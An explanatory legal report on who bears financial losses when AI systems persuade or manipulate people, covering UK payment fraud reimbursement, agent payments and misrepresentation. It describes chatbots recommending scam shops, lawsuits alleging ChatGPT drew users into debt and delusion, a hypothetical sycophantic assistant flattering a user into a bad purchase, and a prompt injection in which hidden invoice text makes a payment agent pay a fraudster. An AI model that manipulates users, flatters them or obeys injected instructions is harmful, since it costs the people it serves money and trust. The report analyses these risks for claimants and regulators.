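# Who bears the loss when an AI system persuades someone to act against their own interests

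## The loss, the people who might pay for it, and four example cases

AI systems now advise people, sell to them and sometimes spend money on their behalf. When one of these systems persuades someone to make a harmful payment, purchase or other commitment, someone has to bear the loss. Claims handlers at banks, advisers, ombudsmen, judges and ultimately rule-makers decide who, working mostly with rules that lawmakers wrote with human salespeople and fraudsters in mind. The law described below is that of England and Wales unless otherwise stated.

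### Why consent is the difficulty

People normally bear the losses that result from what they agree to. An adult who signs up for an overpriced course has to pay for it, and an English court will not release them from the contract merely because it was a bad bargain. This is reasonable because businesses need to be able to rely on agreements, and most people know their own interests better than a judge does.

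Payments work in much the same way. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank. Banks promptly refund unauthorised payments, but consent that a fraudster obtained by lying still counts. If a thief steals someone's banking password and sends himself £4,000, the bank will normally refund it. If he talks the account holder into sending the money, the payment is authorised and the loss falls first on the account holder.

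The loss does not always stay with the user. A court may undo a contract that someone made because of a false statement, or because the other side abused their trust. Consumer law forbids some ways of selling, and since October 2024 the reimbursement requirement has obliged UK payment firms to refund most consumers whom a fraudster tricked into sending money. But these are exceptions, and the user has to show that the facts fit one of them.

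AI persuasion makes it hard to rely on the user's consent, because the system influenced that consent. A cheerful message saying "yes, let's do it" could equally show that the user agreed freely or that the manipulation succeeded. A decision-maker therefore has to look at how the user came to agree, not only at whether they did.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion very broadly, as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users. This covers both sound arguments and confidence tricks. The narrower, everyday sense is more useful for allocating losses. In that sense, persuasion is influence that works through reasons the person can see and weigh. For example, if an AI system selling a training course accurately describes the fee, the pass rate and the local job vacancies, and the customer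 signs up, that is persuasion, even if the customer regrets it later.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. The same system might detect that the customer is afraid of letting their children down, and mention the children each time the customer asks about the fee, without saying anything false. Deception is manipulation that works by planting a false belief, as when the system says the course leads to a government licence that does not exist. Coercion leaves the person's reasoning intact but takes away any acceptable way of refusing. A system that threatens to send the customer's private messages to their employer unless they enrol gives them a real reason to enrol.

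Lies and threats are fairly easy to recognise, and the law has long had remedies for both. Manipulation that contains no lie is harder to identify, because scholars disagree about what else must be present. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the competing definitions by four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The disputes over intent and covertness matter most here.

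Some definitions of manipulation require the manipulator to act intentionally, while others require less. One requires only that a human manipulator have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it, and a definition for language agents by Kenton and colleagues doesn't require intent. The argument for requiring intent is that it distinguishes a chatbot that repeatedly brings up a subject the customer is sensitive about from one that does so once by accident.

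But intent is very hard to establish in a machine. Carroll and colleagues describe a test that Ashton modelled on criminal law. It has four conditions: the system had alternatives, it could observe the result, it foresaw that its action would cause the result, and the result benefited it. Checking foresight requires reading the system's internal picture of the world, which in a language model is implicit and not easy to access. Systems can also influence people without anyone wanting them to. Burtell and Woodside give the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, though Google never meant the chatbot to convince him of that.

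This problem has a partial solution. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a system adapts its behaviour to keep or increase its influence over a person, that behaviour looks like the product of planning. A claims handler can look for this in a chat record, without access to the model, by checking whether the assistant dropped the subject or tried another approach when the user said no.

The argument for counting influence as manipulation only if it is concealed is that people cannot consent to influence they do not notice, and may fail to resist it. Some writers treat concealment as the main difference between manipulation and both persuasion and coercion, which happen in the open. But a salesman can wear a customer down by persistence in plain view, and one common account treats manipulation simply as pressure. Concealment is also hard to measure. Users may be mistaken about how a system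 works, and asking them whether it changed their behaviour can nudge them towards saying yes. If "covert" just means that the user does not understand how the system works, almost every AI system is always covert, sometimes even to its designers.

For allocating a loss, it seems best to define manipulation by its effect on the person's reasoning, as above, without requiring intent or concealment. The user has lost £4,000 whether or not anybody planned it. Intent and concealment still affect how much blame someone deserves. Harm is a separate requirement, because a person can be manipulated into something that does them good, and then there is nothing to compensate.

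### Who might pay

Seven parties could bear some or all of the loss. Whether a party was at fault depends partly on what it can see, and making it pay is more likely to prevent future losses if it can control what causes them.

| Possible payer | What it can usually see | What it can usually control |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their own chat, finances and aims; not the system's instructions or training | The final decision, and how much authority to give an AI agent |
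| Counterparty (whoever receives the money or makes the contract) | The order and the payment; rarely the chat, unless it also runs the AI | The offer, and whether to give a refund |
| Deployer (the business that puts the AI in front of users) | Its instructions to the AI, and often the chat logs | What the AI may sell or recommend, and when a human steps in |
| Developer (the company that builds the AI model) | Training methods, test results and patterns of misuse; not always individual chats | The model's general behaviour and its safeguards |
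| Online platform | Adverts, listings, accounts and complaints | Whether to carry a listing or remove it |
| Sending payment firm | The amount, the payee and the customer's past payments; not the chat | Warnings, delays and refusals |
| Receiving payment firm | Who opened the account, and what flows through it | Whether to open the account or freeze it |

One company can appear in several rows. A firm that trains a model and offers it to the public as an assistant is both developer and deployer, and a shop with its own sales chatbot is both deployer and counterparty.

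Most of the parties in the table who can read the conversation cannot stop the payment. A sending bank sees a customer pay a new payee £4,000 but doesn't know that an AI system spent three weeks persuading the customer to do it. The deployer may hold the full conversation and never learn that a payment took place. Banks are already uneasy about their position. RUSI reports that in October 2026 Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan warned about "rogue agents" and urged customers to understand the risks of a "liability transfer" when they let outside AI agents into their accounts.

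### Four cases

The loss is £4,000 in each of the four illustrative cases below, so any difference in who pays comes from the other facts.

Case 1 is a fraud in which criminals run a chatbot that poses as an investment adviser. A consumer talks to it for several days, comes to trust it, and sends £4,000 by bank transfer to the account it gives her. The investment does not exist. The criminals are both deployer and counterparty, and they are unlikely ever to pay anyone back, so the main practical candidates to cover the loss are the two payment firms. The developer and any platform that advertised the chatbot are less likely candidates.

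In Case 2, everyone involved can be traced. A training company puts its own AI agent on its website, and the agent talks a customer into a £4,000 course that does not suit him. The company and the course are real, and the customer gets what he ordered. His remedies depend on whether the agent made false claims about where the course leads or only played on his fear of unemployment.

Case 3 is the hardest. Over several weeks, a general-purpose assistant encourages a user who wants to start a business. The business is hopeless, but the assistant praises the plan and answers her doubts with more enthusiasm. She then buys £4,000 of stock from an honest supplier who knows nothing about the conversation. Neither the assistant nor the company behind it gains anything from the sale.

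The assistant may have manipulated her even though no one profits from her purchase. As Carroll and colleagues use the term, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. Manipulation can raise that reward when developers optimise a system for human approval, clicks or watch time, so an assistant could have learned to tell people what they like to hear. It would take evidence to show that this happened in a given case, and the user might have bought the stock anyway.

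In Case 4, a fraudster manipulates an AI agent instead of a person. A microbusiness uses the agent, a system that carries out steps such as buying or paying, to settle its invoices. The fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that instructs the agent to use new bank details, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. The agent follows the instruction and pays the fraudster £4,000. The owner did not click on or approve anything. The case adapts a hypothetical in RUSI, where the agent could settle routine invoices below £1,000.

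The bank can argue that the owner consented to this payment when he set up the agent, because a payer can consent in advance without approving each payment. But permission to settle an invoice does not obviously include permission to follow malicious instructions hidden in it, and authority to pay known suppliers at verified bank details is narrower than a general discretion to choose whom to pay. The rules do not make clear how much authority an owner grants when he switches an agent on. The risk is realistic. Bretton Auerbach, who founded a technology company in New York, told CBS News that an agent with someone's credit card can be tricked, for instance by a phishing website that it mistakes for a real shop.

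### What has already happened

The shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. Next bought the brand, the standalone website went offline, and fraudsters put up copies to deceive customers still looking for it. In June the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT was offering fake sites as sources when people asked for shopping recommendations. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026) names Dunelm, the homeware chain, as a second target.

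In November, the company Podqi ran a larger test, asking three chatbots where to buy 151 brands and whether those brands had regional websites or shipped abroad. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites turned up in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and only 9% warned the shopper away. Podqi counted answers rather than purchases, so these figures measure exposure to risky sites, not how much money people lost. None of the four cases quite covers this situation, in which a chatbot with an honest owner shows people a dishonest shop.

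The other reported event is closer to Case 3. In November 2025 Hannah Madden, aged 32, sued OpenAI in California. Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations that filed the suit for her, gives her side in *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. It alleges that ChatGPT built on her interest in new age religion, pushed her to quit her job, and encouraged her to overdraw her bank account and max out her credit cards because "divine forces" would wipe out the debt. She was deep in debt when she left involuntary psychiatric care.

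Hers was one of seven suits. In another, Allan Brooks of Ontario alleges that ChatGPT worked as an ordinary tool for more than two years and then drew him into delusions that caused "devastating financial, reputational, and emotional harm". The claims in these suits are allegations. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. In February 2026, Madden's case joined similar ones in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco.

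### The order of work

It makes sense for the user to try the banks first, because if that claim succeeds they don't have to pursue anyone else. If the money went to a real business, the user may be able to cancel the contract, either because the AI said something false or because it exploited their trust. The next options are a consumer-protection claim against the deployer and then a claim against the company that built or ran the AI, which is usually slower and less certain. Most of these routes require proof that the AI manipulated the user and that this changed their decision, and experiments on AI manipulation are of limited help in proving that. A rule-maker can change who bears the loss, and can look at how mandatory reimbursement has worked in the UK before writing a loss-sharing rule.

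Before doing any of these things, the user should save the chat records on the first day, because users delete conversations, companies close accounts and replace models, and fake websites disappear within days. The user should export the whole conversation with its dates, since a record that begins at the purchase will not show whether the assistant changed its approach after a refusal. They should also note the name of the model and copy anything the assistant had stored about them. According to TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis*, the plaintiffs in those suits all claim that ChatGPT's memory feature let it tailor its replies to their emotional vulnerabilities. Such a claim is difficult to support once the memory is gone. In a case like Case 4, the business should keep the agent's log and the original invoice file, because a screenshot of the invoice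 does not show the hidden text.

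## Claiming the payment back from the banks

The user takes the saved records to the bank that sent the money. The bank has to decide whether the user authorised the payment. It refunds an unauthorised payment under the Payment Services Regulations 2017. If the user did authorise the payment, the bank normally has to refund it only if it was APP fraud, where a fraudster tricks someone into sending money from their own account.

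### Whether the customer authorised the payment

Under regulation 67 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payer can consent to a single payment or a series, and must do so in the form and by the procedure agreed with their payment firm. Most people do this by logging in, choosing a payee and confirming. The users in Cases 1 to 3 all consented in this sense, whatever the AI had told them.

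A handler should still check who sent the money. Suppose the chatbot in Case 1 had persuaded the victim to install software that let the criminals operate her account, and they had made the transfer themselves. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), the main guide to the reimbursement rules, excludes such payments from the APP fraud scheme because the customer did not authorise them. They may instead qualify as unauthorised payments under the 2017 Regulations. A handler who logs the case as APP fraud and then rejects it for lack of authorisation would turn away a claim that could succeed under those Regulations.

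A customer who says they never authorised a payment must tell the firm without undue delay after finding out about it, and within 13 months of the money leaving the account. The firm must then prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical breakdown or other fault in its service affected the payment.

### Philipp v Barclays

Customers who did authorise a payment sometimes argue that the bank should have spotted the fraud and refused to pay. The UK Supreme Court considered this argument in *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)*. A fraudster had deceived Fiona Philipp into transferring £700,000 from her Barclays account to two accounts in the United Arab Emirates. He claimed to work for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, and with the National Crime Agency. Philipp argued that Barclays had a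 duty to hold the payments back while it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was trying to misappropriate her money.

Mrs Philipp relied on the Quincecare duty, named after an earlier case involving Barclays. In that case, an agent who was defrauding the bank's customer gave the instruction, and the judge held that a bank should not carry out an instruction while it has reasonable grounds to suspect such fraud. The Court of Appeal unanimously sided with Mrs Philipp, but in July 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on the main issue. A bank must follow its customer's payment instructions without judging whether the payment is wise. DLA Piper's *Quincecare Duty Recast by the Supreme Court* (2023) quotes Lord Leggatt's statement that this duty "is strict".

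A dishonest agent has no real authority to give away the customer's money, so a bank with grounds for suspicion has to check with the customer. When the customer gives the instruction herself, there is no doubt that she authorised it, however badly someone has misled her.

This makes it very hard for the users in Cases 1 to 3 to argue that the bank was careless to send the £4,000. But Travers Smith's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* notes that the court let Mrs Philipp pursue a different claim that Barclays failed to act promptly to recall the money after the fraud was discovered. A user should therefore ask the bank to recall the payment in their first phone call, and write down the time.

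According to HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), the government has changed the law to let banks delay some payments by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect APP fraud and need more time to contact the customer. The change does not make a bank liable for every fraud it fails to stop.

### How reimbursement became mandatory

In 2016 the consumer group Which? made a super-complaint to the Payment Systems Regulator, the UK body that later made the reimbursement rules. This is a formal complaint about a whole market, which the regulator has to answer. Which? objected that people tricked into making bank transfers had much less protection than people who paid by card. In 2019 participating banks agreed to refund many victims under a voluntary scheme, the Contingent Reimbursement Model Code. A customer's chances of a refund still depended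 partly on whether their bank had signed up.

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 required the Payment Systems Regulator to introduce a mandatory reimbursement scheme, which came into force on 7 October 2024. Unlike the old code, the scheme makes reimbursement compulsory for firms within its scope and requires the firm that receives the money to share the cost with the firm that sends it (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). Regulation Tomorrow also reports that an independent evaluation found net benefits in the first year.

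The regulator put the requirement into the rules of Faster Payments, the system that carries most UK bank transfers. The Bank of England made matching rules for CHAPS, which consumers mostly use for large or urgent payments. Firms also had until April 2025 to add the right to reimbursement to their customers' contracts, so customers can sue to enforce it.

### Which payments qualify

A payment qualifies only if the customer authorised it and sent it by Faster Payments or CHAPS to a UK account that someone else controls. The customer must also have been deceived about who would receive the money or what it was for. The Case 1 victim meets this last condition because she thought she was making an investment, even though she meant to send the money to the account she used.

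The regulator's guidance, quoted by RUSI, describes a fraudster who uses dishonest conduct to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into making the transfer. This helps victims of AI persuasion because it covers more than outright lies. For example, a fraudster might run a chatbot that mostly exploits loneliness and says little that is false. But there must still be a fraudster acting dishonestly, so manipulation alone isn't enough. The 2025 policy statement refers only to consumers who were deceived, so a claim is weaker if it involves no false statement.

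The Payment Systems Regulator does not limit the scheme to particular kinds of APP fraud or particular techniques, so a victim is in the same position whether a chatbot or a person deceived them.

Individuals, microenterprises and charities can all claim as "consumers" under the rules. The customer can be outside the UK, provided the sending and receiving accounts are in the UK. The scheme doesn't cover accounts at credit unions, municipal banks and national savings banks.

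Several common ways of paying a fraudster also fall outside it:

- **Card payments.** These travel over other payment systems.
- **International payments.** Mrs Philipp sent her money to the United Arab Emirates, so she could not have used the scheme even if it had existed at the time.
- **Payments through a crypto exchange.** The customer typically sends money to their own account at the exchange and then pays the fraudster in cryptocurrency. The first payment goes to an account the customer controls, and the second doesn't use Faster Payments or CHAPS.
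- **Transfers between the customer's own accounts.** If the customer then sends the money on to a fraudster by Faster Payments, that last payment can qualify, because the scheme covers frauds with several steps.
- **Civil disputes.** In these the customer has paid a legitimate supplier and the goods or services are missing, defective or otherwise disappointing.

Payments for unlawful purposes and payments made before 7 October 2024 are also excluded.

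In Case 1 the criminals choose how the victim pays. If their chatbot had helped her open an account at a crypto exchange, she could have lost the same £4,000 to the same lie, with no right to reimbursement under this scheme. A handler therefore needs to trace the whole path of the money before deciding anything else.

### Careless and vulnerable customers

A firm can refuse a claim if the customer was complicit in the fraud or fell below the consumer standard of caution through gross negligence. The regulator describes gross negligence as a "significant degree of carelessness" and a higher bar than ordinary negligence. The firm has to prove gross negligence, and cannot use its terms and conditions to shift that burden to the customer.

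The standard has four parts. Customers should take notice of warnings from their bank or a competent national authority, report the fraud promptly once they learn of it or suspect it, answer the bank's reasonable requests for information, and, if the bank asks, either report the fraud to the authorities or let the bank do so. The standard does not require customers to recognise an implausible story, so a bank cannot reject the Case 1 claim just because the victim trusted a chatbot that promised unlikely returns.

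AI persuasion will probably cause the most argument over warnings. The customer only has to take notice of a specific, directed warning that clearly assesses how likely the payment is to be a scam. A generic message that appears before every transfer would not qualify. Suppose the chatbot had told the Case 1 victim that banks call payees fraudulent to keep customers' savings, and her bank then phoned to say that this payee looked like a fraud. If she paid anyway, she would have ignored a proper warning, and the bank would have some grounds for refusing to reimburse her. Her best answer would be that the chatbot had prepared her to dismiss the call, which makes her look less careless. The chat log would be important evidence for both sides.

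Firms rarely try to refuse claims on this ground, or rarely succeed when they do. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) puts the number refused at about 1,700 claims in the first quarter of 2026, or 2%.

If the customer was vulnerable, the firm cannot apply the standard of caution. The regulator uses the FCA's definition of a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. The vulnerability may be temporary, as after a bereavement. This exception doesn't cover everyone with a vulnerable characteristic, because the firm has to consider how far the customer's circumstances led to their being defrauded. The test suits manipulation cases well, since a chat log may show that the system repeatedly brought up the customer's grief or debts.

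### Deadlines, the excess and the cap

The customer has 13 months from the last payment in the fraud to make a claim. The sending firm tells any receiving firm about the claim within two hours, gives it a chance to supply evidence, and normally has five business days to decide. The sending firm can pause this period while it waits for information, for example about the customer's vulnerability, but it must close the claim by the end of the 35th business day and give its reasons in writing.

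A customer who disagrees can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which considers what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. Once the sending firm has closed a claim, even if an ombudsman or a court later orders it to pay, it cannot recover half the cost from the receiving firm, so it has a financial reason to get its first decision right. If the bank in Case 1 wrongly rejects the victim's claim and then loses, it bears the whole refund.

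The sending firm may deduct an excess of up to £100 from the refund, unless the customer is vulnerable. The regulator allowed this so that customers would still have some reason to be careful. Refunds are capped at £85,000, including for vulnerable customers. The regulator expected 99.8% of APP frauds by number, and 90% by value, to be fully reimbursable under the cap if they were otherwise within scope.

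Once the sending firm has refunded the customer, it can claim half of the refund from the receiving firm. The argument for making the receiving firm pay is that it provides the fraudster's account and needs a financial incentive to detect him.

| Loss and treatment | Refund to victim | Left with victim | Sending firm bears | Receiving firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4,000, full excess | £3,900 | £100 | £1,950 | £1,950 |
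| £4,000, sending firm waives the excess | £4,000 | £0 | £2,050 | £1,950 |
| £120,000, excess deducted before the cap | £85,000 | £35,000 | £42,500 | £42,500 |
| £120,000, cap applied before the excess | £84,900 | £35,100 | £42,450 | £42,450 |

In the second row, the sending firm chooses not to deduct the £100 excess and bears that cost itself, because the regulator's policy statement requires firms to calculate every split as though the sending firm had deducted £100. Read literally, this requirement also covers claims by vulnerable customers, even though the sending firm isn't allowed to deduct an excess from them.

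For the £120,000 loss, the order of the two steps changes the victim's reimbursement by £100. The wording of the policy statement slightly favours £85,000, because it presents the cap as the most that a firm has to reimburse. That suggests subtracting the excess from the loss before applying the cap. But the statement is only guidance. The regulator's legal instruments and the payment systems' rules prevail over it, so a handler with a loss this large should check the calculation against those.

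### Cases 1, 2 and 3

Case 1 fits the scheme, assuming the criminals' account was in the UK. The victim authorised a bank transfer to someone else's account because the criminals deceived her about its purpose. She should get £3,900 back, or £4,000 if she was vulnerable. Her bank and the criminals' bank will both lose money, even though neither saw the conversation.

The shoppers who found fake shoe and homeware shops through ChatGPT are in a similar position. They could claim if they paid by UK bank transfer, and the chatbot's role would not affect the claim. They would have to seek refunds for card payments another way.

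The claim in Case 2 probably fails. The customer paid a real training company for a real course and received it. Frontier Economics (2026), whose evaluation the regulator commissioned, defines a civil dispute as one about the quality, delivery or terms of goods or services, which fits his complaint well. If the company's AI agent only played on his fear of unemployment, it is hard to see how he could call this APP fraud.

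He has a better argument if the agent told him that the course led to a government licence that doesn't exist. The Payment Systems Regulator explains that civil disputes are excluded because "the consumer has not been deceived", but in this case he was deceived. The company could answer that he intended to buy a course from it and did, so the money reached the right recipient for the right purpose. That answer would be much weaker if the managers had invented the licence and sold the course as a way to take people's money. If the agent made it up and nobody at the company knew, there may be no dishonest person involved. A bank would most likely treat this as a civil dispute, and he would do better to pursue the company.

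Case 3 fails more clearly. The user bought £4,000 of stock from the supplier, as she intended. The supplier was honest, and nobody behind the assistant was trying to take her money. She complains that weeks of praise distorted her judgement about whether to buy at all. But the scheme protects people who are wrong about where their money is going or why, and she was right about both. Because of the Philipp judgment, she also can't rely on the argument that the bank should have questioned the purchase.

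### Payments by AI agents

In Case 4, the hidden text in the invoice misled the microbusiness's AI agent rather than its owner. Arzu Abbasova, writing for RUSI, argues that this sort of payment falls between the two refund routes. The bank can call it authorised, but it may not involve enough of a human decision to count as APP fraud.

The business is an eligible type of claimant for APP fraud reimbursement because microenterprises count as consumers. However, the definition covers deceiving a consumer, and here the fraudster deceived software. The Payment Systems Regulator has said that in a similar situation, where an accountant or lawyer makes a payment for a client, the payment may qualify if the client personally authorised it. But the owner in Case 4 never saw the payment order.

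Even if he did not personally authorise the payment under the reimbursement scheme, it may still count as authorised under the 2017 Regulations, because the tests differ. Switching the agent on could be enough for advance consent under the Regulations but not for personal authorisation under the scheme.

The owner's best reply is that he consented only to payments to his real suppliers. The strength of this argument depends on what he agreed with his bank. His claim that the payment was unauthorised is strong if they had set up a list of approved payees and the agent paid someone not on it, but weak if he told the agent to pay whatever invoices came in. If he simply gave the agent his password, the bank can argue that he failed in his duty to take all reasonable steps to keep it safe. He can reply that sharing a password was not the procedure they had agreed for giving consent.

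Some agents may work through a payment initiation service, a regulated business that sends payment orders to a bank at the customer's request. The 2017 Regulations forbid the service from changing the payee the customer gave it. This rule would help the owner if he had supplied the correct bank details and the agent then replaced them. It would help less if the agent took the details from the fraudulent invoice, because there would be no earlier payee to change.

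He could also rely on the part of the Philipp judgment about agents. Fountain Court (2026) explain that if a bank should have inquired about an agent's instruction and didn't, it may have acted without the customer's authority and so had no right to debit the account. The bank doesn't need to inquire if the instruction is clear and the agent has apparent authority, meaning that the customer has led the bank to believe the agent may act for him. A failed check of the payee's name against the account, or a sudden change in a regular supplier's details, might give the bank reason to inquire. It is uncertain whether this argument would work for software. An AI system isn't a legal person and may not count as an agent in this sense. The Quincecare line of cases also concerns dishonest agents, whereas the AI system in Case 4 was deceived by the fraudster.

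The owner should make both claims at once. He should say that he did not authorise the payment and that, if the bank finds he did, it was APP fraud. The first claim could return the full £4,000 and the second £3,900. He should attach the saved invoice file and the agent's log to both.

Lawyers who advise businesses on payments have started to suggest a clearer rule. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* points out that users often specify only an outcome, such as avoiding late fees, and leave the agent to decide which payments to make. Pinsent Masons give the example of an agent with a budget of £100 a month whose user has not authorised any particular payment. They suggest that regulators might split authorisation into stages, starting with the user's permission for the agent to act within set limits. A dispute like Case 4 would then be mostly about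 whether the agent stayed within its limits, which is easier to check than what the owner intended.

Freshfields (2026) suggest that regulators might instead apply the APP fraud model. The sending firm would refund the customer and recover half from the receiving firm, so the owner in Case 4 would do as well as the victim in Case 1. This is simple and would refund businesses quickly. But agents can make many payments very quickly, so the total cost to payment firms could be significant. Freshfields advise these firms to consider sharing the risk by contract with the developers of agents. That seems sensible, because banks cannot see the hidden text in an invoice, while the people who build and configure an agent can influence whether it follows such text.

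### What regulators proposed in 2026

UK authorities spent much of 2026 asking these questions and had not answered them by early December. The FCA's priorities for the year included working with the Treasury on whether the rules need to change for payments by AI agents, according to The Payments Association's *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*. In July the Treasury opened a general consultation on payment law, in which it acknowledged that the 2017 Regulations predate these systems "and may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI". It asked whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, but proposed no rule on who should pay when an agent goes wrong. It also asked which parts of payment law the FCA should take over, so a future rule might come from the FCA's rulebook instead of legislation.

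In October the FCA announced plans for a framework for "agentic finance" that would cover the identity of agents, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Delegated authority matters most to the owner in Case 4.

The FCA followed this in late November with a page of expectations for firms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an AI agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities this would bring. Technology companies may need authorisation themselves if their agents provide payment services, whatever they call their business.

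These expectations leave a good deal to each bank's discretion. A bank might refuse instructions from outside agents altogether, or accept them only within limits the customer has set. For now, a business that wants to use an agent should first find out its bank's position and get any limits on payees and amounts in writing.

The Payment Systems Regulator, which the government is merging into the FCA, is separately reviewing the reimbursement requirement. It has published plans to consult formally in December 2026 and decide in May 2027, with any changes taking effect within six months of the decision. There was no sign of the consultation by 5 December, so there are no proposals yet on caution or civil disputes.

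The Payment Systems Regulator will consult on claims that firms cannot resolve within 35 business days, and will consider whether firms need clearer guidance on the standard of caution, civil disputes and transfers between a customer's own accounts. It also planned to discuss the 13-month limit and some types of investment scam with the industry and consumer groups over the summer, but its timetable does not include payments by AI agents.

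Clearer guidance on caution could help the victim in Case 1 if it covered fraudsters who coach people to ignore their bank's warnings. Guidance on civil disputes could help the customer in Case 2 if it explained when a real company's false claims amount to fraud. Neither would help the user in Case 3, whose loss involved no fraud. The regulator would have to extend the scheme to cover such losses.

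## Cancelling a contract because the AI said something false

If the bank treats the complaint in Case 2 as a civil dispute, the customer has to seek his £4,000 from the training company, and he needs a legal ground for cancelling the contract. The most obvious ground is misrepresentation, a false statement of fact or law that leads someone to make a contract. Such a contract binds both sides until the misled person chooses to cancel it. The victim in Case 1 could cancel on this ground too, but a claim against criminals she can't find is worthless.

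Under the basic test in *When chatbots mislead* (Young, 2026), a party can cancel a contract over a false statement only if the other party, or that party's agent, made the statement and it induced them to enter the contract. Young argues that autonomous AI systems challenge the traditional rules' reliance on human intention and agency.

### Facts, opinions and silence

The seller must have made the statement before the contract, and it must be a statement of fact, not opinion, according to Which?'s *Misrepresentation Act 1967*. "92% of our students find work within six months" is a statement of fact. "This course will change your life" is sales talk, which doesn't count because nobody should take it literally. A false claim about what the law requires does count, such as a claim that nobody may work in a trade without the course's certificate.

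An opinion can imply a fact. In Smith v Land and House Property Corporation (1884), the owner of a hotel described a tenant who was behind with his rent as "a most desirable tenant". The Court of Appeal held that this was a misrepresentation, because an owner who gives such an opinion implies that he knows facts to support it. A training company is also well placed to know how its students do. If its AI agent tells a customer that he has an excellent chance of a job, but the company's records show that people with his background rarely find one, he can argue that the agent misstated a fact.

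Half-truths can also be misrepresentations. The seller in Dimmock v Hallett (1866) truthfully said that tenants occupied the farms on his land, but this was misleading because he left out that they had given notice to leave. A seller also has to correct a statement that was true when made but becomes false before the customer signs. For example, a company that gives its agent last year's placement rate has to update it when the new figures come in.

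A seller who stays completely silent is usually safe. The leading case is Smith v Hughes (1871), which the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) discusses at length. A racehorse trainer bought oats from a farmer, thinking they were old, and refused to go through with the purchase when they turned out to be new. The English judges held that a buyer's mistake about the quality of the goods doesn't release him, even if the seller knew about it and said nothing. The trainer could have refused the oats if the farmer had deceived him, or had known that he thought the contract itself promised old oats.

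### When the AI's words are the seller's

The best-known ruling on chatbot statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot said that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already flown. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days. The airline refused because its policy, which was on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

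Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for the difference in fares, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

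The decision does not bind English courts. Hedley (2024), in a message to other private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as low-level and "only rather superficially analyzed". The case also concerned damages for carelessness, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a customer could cancel the contract. But the reasoning about the website is simple and hard to rebut, and lawyers elsewhere still use it. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) begins its discussion of South African law with Moffatt.

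English guidance is similar. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements on a business's website as made by or for that business, because offering the chatbot there implies that the business has authorised the information. But someone who merely passes on AI output, identifies it as such, and has no knowledge or belief about its contents is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

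The statement is influential but has no legal force, and English judges have yet to test it. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* notes the lack of English authority on statements by AI, and 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* says few cases in this area have reached the courts. No reported common-law decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle the point.

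The most relevant recent rulings are German. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither of them held. MME (2026) reports that the court treated the false answers as misleading commercial acts by the company itself. The chatbot had not copied the claim from the clinic's website, which never described the directors as specialists, according to the judgment (available from Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, and compares the decision with Moffatt. But the court applied unfair competition law and ordered the clinic to stop making the claim, so the case offers little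 guidance on cancelling contracts. The ruling was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

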